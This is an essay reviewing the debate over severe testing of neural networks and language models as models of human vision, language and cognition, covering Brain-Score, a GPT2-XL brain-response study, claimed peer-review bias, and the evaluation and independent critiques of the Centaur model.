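In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) speak for the group around Brain-Score. They accuse Bowers and colleagues of disputing the leading models without producing better ones, of avoiding public benchmarks and of favouring a "fragmented, phenomenon-specific" approach. In their view, models of vision can advance only through open comparisons that the whole community shares. They have good reason to want this, because a laboratory that picks its own tests can pick the ones its model passes.

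DiCarlo and colleagues were also extending Brain-Score with a controlled experiment by Baker and Elder on how people use the overall arrangement of a shape. Baker and Elder had found an "enormous difference" between people and the networks they tested, including a vision transformer. DiCarlo and colleagues reported that some models predicted the human data about as well as the noise in those data allows.

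Bowers and colleagues welcome the addition, provided the benchmark measures how well a model reproduces the effect of each manipulation instead of ranking models by overall accuracy. That condition seems right. They also point out that their own toolbox, MindSet, is open to everyone too. The two sides now agree on openness and disagree only about what the score should measure.

Love and Mok object to the laboratory findings themselves. Their title refers to a 1973 paper by Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI, who complained that psychologists kept discovering effects and settling either-or questions without getting closer to a complete theory. Love and Mok fear that a checklist of such effects would repeat the mistake, and they dismiss many of the effects as trivia. Bowers and colleagues respond by asking what other science doesn't break complex phenomena into parts. Two other commentators, Summerfield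 and Thompson, complain that a model of crowding typically can't explain how the visual system fills in missing parts of a scene. Bowers and colleagues reply that current DNNs explain neither crowding nor filling-in.

Newell's warning applies more to building a separate small model for each effect than to using a checklist. Part of his remedy was to build one model that performs many tasks. Running a single DNN through all 30 MindSet image sets tests whether one model can account for the whole collection, which is close to what Newell wanted.

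Love and Mok would also replace falsification with a Bayesian comparison of which model is most probable given the data. If two models start out equally plausible, the more probable one is the one that gave the data a higher probability. Bowers and colleagues reply that the result then depends entirely on which data are included.

One of the two invented models from the first section classifies purely by texture, and the other uses shape but misreads one image in ten. On 90 images where shape and texture indicate the same label, the texture model gives people's answers a probability of 1 every time. The shape model gives each answer a probability of 0.9, and 0.9 multiplied by itself 90 times is about 0.00008. The comparison therefore favours the texture model by about 13,000 to 1, although people in the example use shape. Adding a single image on which the cues conflict rules out the texture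 model, because it gives people's answer to that image a probability of zero. Bayesian comparison works here, but only if the test includes such an image.

### Sentences chosen by a language model

In 2026 the argument resumed under *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a post on Infinite Faculty, the newsletter of the Google DeepMind researcher Andrew Lampinen. The post condenses *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025). Lampinen argues that systems trained on large and varied experience learn differently from systems trained on toy problems. In one experiment, simulated agents that learned language by acting in a three-dimensional world handled new combinations of words with 100 percent accuracy, much better than agents that learned from still images. Lampinen also warns against "setting your own homework", where a researcher who believes the mind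 works by logic designs a logic puzzle and shows that a logical model solves it.

Bowers replied that people arrive at a laboratory with a lifetime of varied experience, so a simple, artificial test can probe whatever solution that experience produced. This is a good answer about testing. The experiments in the post show that toy *training* changes what a system learns, but that is no reason to distrust a toy *test* of a system that has already learned in the real world.

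Lampinen then offered an example of a language model passing a real experiment. In a 2024 study, Greta Tuckute and colleagues scanned five people while they read 1,000 varied sentences. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the average response of the brain's language areas in the left hemisphere from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2. EL Gazette reports that they then searched 1.8 million sentences for 250 that should produce a strong response and 250 that should produce a weak one. When they showed the new sentences to three new people, the responses rose and fell as predicted, according to Neuroscience News' *Complex Sentences Fire Up Brain’s Language Centers*.

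Bowers agreed that this was an experiment, since the researchers had manipulated the sentences to test a hypothesis, but denied that it was a severe test. Complex sentences produced more activity than easy ones, and Bowers expected that many other models, and many people without a model, would predict this.

Whether Bowers is right depends on which claim is being tested. One modest claim is that GPT2-XL's activity contains information that predicts how strongly the language areas respond. If the fit to the first five people had been a fluke, the two sets of sentences would probably have produced similar responses in the new people. The prediction could easily have failed, so the study tested this claim well, even with only three new people.

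There is little evidence for the bolder claim that GPT2-XL processes sentences as the brain does. The prediction concerned only the average activity of the language areas. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reports that the main influences on this activity were surprisal and how well formed the sentence was. A crude model that tracked only those two properties might well have chosen similar sentences.

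One finding makes the result less obvious than Bowers suggests. MIT's *Complex, unfamiliar sentences make the brain’s language network work harder* (2024) reports that unusual sentences such as "Buy sell signals remains a particular" produced the most activity, while nonsensical strings of words produced little. If the language areas simply worked harder as reading got harder, the nonsense should have produced high activity too. A slightly better theory, that these areas respond to difficulty only when the words still form something like a sentence, would predict both results.

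Bowers named no particular rival, though, and offered an expectation rather than a result. Researchers could check it fairly directly by generating predictions from a simple model based on surprisal and well-formedness, then scanning people as they read only the sentences on which those predictions differ from those of the model based on GPT2-XL. This would apply the method of Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte to sentences. If the responses matched the GPT2-XL model's predictions, Bowers's objection would be much weaker.

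### Breadth as a test

Lampinen also argues that handling a broad range of tasks is itself a test of a model. Many different mechanisms can solve a narrow task, and some of them could never work outside it. For example, a researcher can hand-build a model that judges whether two shapes from a limited set are the same or different. People can make that judgment about almost anything, so the model's success is weak evidence of how they do it. Lampinen cites work by Anne Collins on learning from rewards, in which researchers could distinguish the rival explanations only once the tasks were complex enough.

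The demand for severity also applies to the small models that Bowers and colleagues defend. If designers build a network to be sensitive to the relations between parts, it is certain to show that sensitivity, so by Mayo's weak severity requirement the result is no evidence that people work the same way. JIM has a better defence than most, because Hummel and Stankiewicz published their experiments with altered line figures four years after the paper that introduced it, and people could have responded differently from the model. But JIM handles only simple drawings, so nobody can test it on much of human vision.

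Bowers saw value in breadth, and said in the exchange that a model is impressive if it accounts for a range of experimental results in one domain, such as the networks that reproduce many findings about how seeing one string of letters speeds up the recognition of a similar word. Lampinen answered that even such a model may do the task differently from people. He proposed the harder standard of adding whatever is missing to a general model so that it explains the effect and can still do other things.

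How much a broader set of tests adds depends on how similar the new tests are to the old ones. Bowers and colleagues report that DNNs succeed at same-different judgments only when the test images resemble the training images. Testing the networks on unfamiliar kinds of images revealed this limit, and both Lampinen and Bowers can use that kind of breadth.

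## Peer review, the Centaur dispute and the article's reception

In the 2023 article, Bowers and colleagues partly blame peer review for how few severe tests researchers run. In a passage that Mayo quotes on Error Statistics, they report that reviewers and editors often don't consider falsifying results enough for a paper, and that authors who want to publish in the top venues must also supply "solutions", meaning models that do resemble humans. So researchers have good career reasons to run benchmark studies, which tend to find similarities, and to avoid controlled experiments, which often find differences.

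### The evidence about peer review

The evidence is quotations from reviews and editors' letters about the authors' own submissions. Bowers had already presented many of them in the 2022 workshop talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They show that some reviewers and editors apply this standard and say so openly. They can't establish how common the standard is, because the authors chose the quotations, or whether it changes which papers get published, because reviewers usually give several reasons for rejecting a paper. The article doesn't compare acceptance rates for equally good papers that reach opposite conclusions. Researchers could make that comparison by sending reviewers two versions of a paper with identical methods, one reporting that a network resembles people and the other that it doesn't.

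If the bias is real, it would undermine even the good tests that researchers do run. Suppose ten laboratories each run a test that a false claim has a 20 percent chance of passing. On average, two will report a pass, and if journals print only those two results, the claim will appear to have passed every test. Bowers and colleagues compare this to psychology, where a bias against null results led to many false conclusions.

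Golan and colleagues doubt that the field has such a bias, and critics of DNNs have managed to publish. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a very long critique by Bowers and colleagues, and the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* accepted their study of the relations between an object's parts. But some published failures come with a fix. A well-known 2018 paper is titled "ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", and the second half of the title describes the kind of solution that reviewers are said to want. Counting published failures could settle the matter only if we knew how many appeared without a fix.

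Other commentators put less weight on falsification. Michael Tarr, a vision scientist, asked for "less handwringing about what current models can't do". He suggested that readers treat strong claims of likeness as marketing, and told a story about a fool who buys a pig because a brochure suggests that pigs can fly. Love and Mok did not share the "enthusiasm for falsifying models that are a priori wrong and incomplete". Their objection is fair up to a point, since no current model is a complete account of vision. But a narrower claim, such as that a network recognises objects by shape, could be true and is worth testing. These remarks are better evidence of attitudes in the field than anonymous reviews, because Tarr, Love and Mok published them under their own names.

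Bowers and colleagues also complain that researchers overstate weak results. Sexton and Love (2022) replaced the activity in one layer of a network with activity derived from people's brain responses to the same pictures. The network still identified objects more often than chance, which they took as evidence that brains and networks represent objects similarly. But according to the supplement, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to under 10 in one experiment, and from about 58 to under 2 in the other. So a strong conclusion can pass peer review on thin evidence, though we don't know whether a paper with the opposite conclusion would have been harder to publish.

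### Mayo's post and Bowers's reply

Mayo endorsed the article's main argument in her January 2026 post, calling the step from good predictions to a shared mechanism "a familiar mistake". She also advised the authors to say "falsifying results" instead of "negative results". In statistics, a null result usually means only that a study failed to find an effect, perhaps because it was too small. When people change their answer after an object's parts swap places and a network doesn't, the experimenters have found a difference. Her distinction makes the comparison with psychology more damaging to the reviewers, because an editor can decline a null result as ambiguous but can't decline a falsifying one on those grounds.

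She claimed no expertise in the experiments and assumed they had no hidden flaw. To her, the newest benchmarks seemed to be moving towards severe testing, but as an outsider she could "only speculate".

Bowers replied in the comments that there had been some progress, but not much. He cited as progress a Brain-Score competition in which researchers had to build benchmarks that make models fail. As a counterexample, he cited MindSet, his group's toolbox of psychological experiments, which NeurIPS had rejected twice and ICLR, another machine-learning conference, once.

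Both conferences reject roughly seven papers in ten. If the decisions were independent, an average paper would be rejected three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so by the article's own standard these rejections are a poor test of whether reviewers are biased. The reviewers' comments are more informative. One complained that even after running the experiments it was "unclear what we should do or not do to improve the designs". That complaint is reasonable at a conference where most people are trying to build better models, but it has no bearing on whether the models resemble people, which is what the toolbox is meant to test.

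### How Binz and colleagues tested Centaur

Bowers's longest example was Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) as a model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments that they had written out as text, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained the model to predict only these choices, not the wording of the instructions.

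For the main test, they held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability each model gave to those people's choices. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 and the specialised cognitive models 0.56, which means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with about 57 percent for the specialised models.

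Bowers describes Centaur as beating cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues write "all but one experiment", but their 14 baseline models cover most of the 160 experiments, not all of them, so there must have been fewer than 160 comparisons. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which repeats the evaluation with much smaller models, uses a dash to mark experiments that have no cognitive baseline.

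Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on altered tasks. In one Psych-101 experiment, people travel by spaceship to planets in search of treasure, and the altered version replaces the spaceships with magic carpets. Another adds a third option to a two-option game. They also tested Centaur on logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
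|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Guessing at random among three options would score ln 3, or about 1.10, so the cognitive model in the third row was hardly better than guessing. Centaur's 0.42 is still impressive. It also predicted people's behaviour well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

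Finally, they let Centaur make its own choices and fed these back to it, which they call a much stronger test. In the horizon task, where people choose between two options with uncertain rewards, it earned an average of 54.1 points against 52.8 for people. In another simulation, using economic games, it correctly predicted humans' moves 64 percent of the time and an artificial agent's moves 35 percent of the time. People had shown the same imbalance. This was probably the most severe of the tests, because a model that was only good at spotting patterns might have predicted both humans and the agent.

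Bowers wrote in his comment to Mayo that in all 160 experiments the team had scored Centaur on withheld data without assessing the effect of a manipulation. That fairly describes the main test, but it omits the altered tasks and the simulations. His complaint still applies to the magic carpets, because Binz and colleagues measured how well Centaur predicted choices in the new story, not whether the change of story affected its choices in the same way as people's.

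### Digit lists and reaction times

In the digit span test, a standard measure of short-term memory, people repeat a list of digits and manage about seven. The altered tasks in the *Nature* paper did not include longer lists for this test. In posts on the social network Bluesky, Bowers (2025) reported that when his group lengthened the lists, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. The comment to Mayo has "often" instead of "sometimes", but in either case Centaur lacks the memory limit that the test measures.

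The probable explanation is that each prompt contains the whole history of a session, so the digits are still in the text when the model has to repeat them, as if a person could look back at the list. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares language models with people on several memory tasks, reports accuracy of .750 for the models and .327 for people on lists of nine digits, but it warns that these figures do not estimate capacity because the history stayed visible.

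This possible defence of Centaur weakens the evidence for it, because if copying visible digits isn't remembering them, a good score on the original digit-span data doesn't show that Centaur models human memory. The *CogBattery* models also did worse than people at repeating three digits backwards (.611 against .961), so unlimited access to the list can't be the only difference between them.

The reaction-time result seems weaker to me than the digits result. Bowers's group found that Centaur would give accurate responses in 1 millisecond, or in any other time they asked for. But a language model has no reaction time in the human sense, and Centaur writes "1 millisecond" because it was asked to. Binz and colleagues had instead estimated reaction times from Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, since people take longer when they are less certain. Over nearly four million responses, Centaur's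 uncertainty accounted for more of the variation in reaction times than Llama's or the cognitive models' did. Bowers's test shows that Centaur will follow an instruction no human could, but it doesn't challenge the finding about uncertainty.

### Independent tests of Centaur

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, pointed out that a model can predict people's next choices well and still behave nothing like them when it makes the choices itself. For example, if someone makes 100 choices between two options and switches once, after the better option changes, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But when the rule plays the game alone, it never switches.

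They found a milder version of this in Centaur. In a game where the better option changed after 50 trials, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. Llama, which had predicted the choices less well, adapted more like the learner that had produced them. (That learner was a simple mathematical model and not a group of people, so this part says less about human likeness than it might.)

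The second game was the horizon task, this time with a comparison to human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Namazova and colleagues report that Centaur did not reproduce this effect, whereas Binz and colleagues report that it explored about as much as people do. The two teams used different measures. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better option as the game went on. A model can match people on average and still get the pattern over time wrong, but this does not easily explain the conflicting reports about exploration.

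On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, people have to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people did, sticking to the old rule and losing track of the right one. A specialised model predicted people's choices better and behaved more like people. Namazova and colleagues accept that a black box could be a useful stand-in for human participants if it behaved like them, so they did not require Centaur to explain anything.

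Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information that Centaur should need. They took the four tasks on which it best matched people and deleted the instructions, or replaced them with a command to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of past choices, it still predicted choices better on two.

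They conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues in the data. The first part of the experiment supports this only modestly, because the remaining text described each trial and its outcome, so a careful reader could have guessed the task. Centaur also did better with the real instructions than without them. The stripped-down sequences are more informative, because if a model can beat the specialised theories without knowing the task, beating them is a low bar, as Bowers and colleagues had said about comparisons between models in general.

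### Why two journals declined the critique

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and four co-authors call Psych-101 a valuable resource, but argue that nobody had tested Centaur severely, that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that even a model without these faults would not explain anything. *Nature* rejected the critique, and Bowers quotes part of the editor's letter in his comment to Mayo. The editor wrote that Binz and colleagues had acknowledged that Centaur was not a theory, "nor should it be expected to replicate in extreme situations". The editor also mentioned an "exchange", so Binz and colleagues had presumably written a reply, although they do not seem to have published it.

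Bowers answers that it is not extreme to expect a model of short-term memory to have a limited short-term memory. I think he is right, even if a list of 256 digits is extreme. The *CogBattery* results suggest that a difference between language models and people would already appear with nine digits.

The editor's other reason is better. Binz and colleagues do write that turning the model into a theory is the next step, and they give an example of how Centaur might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of them, people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that blends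 the two strategies fitted the data about as well as Centaur and is easy to understand. They seem to have tested it on the same people whose choices led to it, so it still needs testing on new data. This use of Centaur requires only good predictions, so it would work even if Centaur were nothing like a mind.

*eLife*, the next journal to see the critique, objected that it would "hinge on one result that could change with training data/regime". Bowers grants that another model might pass, but says that the one in *Nature* doesn't. In the sentences he quotes, neither journal asked for a "solution". The letters are therefore stronger evidence that criticism of a prominent model is hard to publish than they are of the particular bias described in the 2023 article. Liu and Ding did get their criticism through peer review, at *National Science Open*, about five months after Centaur appeared.

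### Language learning

Bowers has since applied the same argument to how children learn language, in a 2025 paper in *Psychological Review*. By his account, it reviews a dozen or more studies whose authors claim that the success of language models undermines the need for innate knowledge of language. He says none of them ran a severe test. The models had orders of magnitude more data than a child, easier tasks, extra information, or a memory for hundreds or thousands of words.

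The traditional argument is that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without some built-in help. A model trained on thousands of times more language could succeed whether or not that argument is correct, so its success doesn't test the argument.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that the record of neural networks highlights "the importance of innate linguistic priors". The gap in data gives this some support, but children also see, act and talk with people while they learn, and any of these might make up for hearing fewer words. A more direct test is to restrict the model's training data, as the BabyLM challenge does with limits meant to be closer to a child's experience.

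### Similar advice from other researchers

University of Edinburgh course slides on Centaur list "No severe testing" among the criticisms and cite Bowers. Other researchers give much the same advice as the 2023 article without citing it, so we can't say it persuaded them.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, argue that a good fit to behaviour is not enough, because a model can fit well overall and still fail on the few comparisons an experiment was designed around. They recommend building evaluations around those comparisons, then altering the model to find which parts produce the match. They view Centaur more favourably than Bowers does, and cite it as an example of the broad coverage that strengthens a claim of likeness.

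Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, also calls for experiments that test hypotheses, but warns that researchers can misread failures as easily as successes. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that language models such as GPT-2 were much worse than people at handling nested clauses. The researchers had given people examples, instructions and feedback without giving GPT-2 any of these. When Lampinen gave language models a comparable introduction to the task, they did better than people even in the hardest conditions. The original test was quite likely to fail a model that had the ability, so it was not severe by Mayo's definition.
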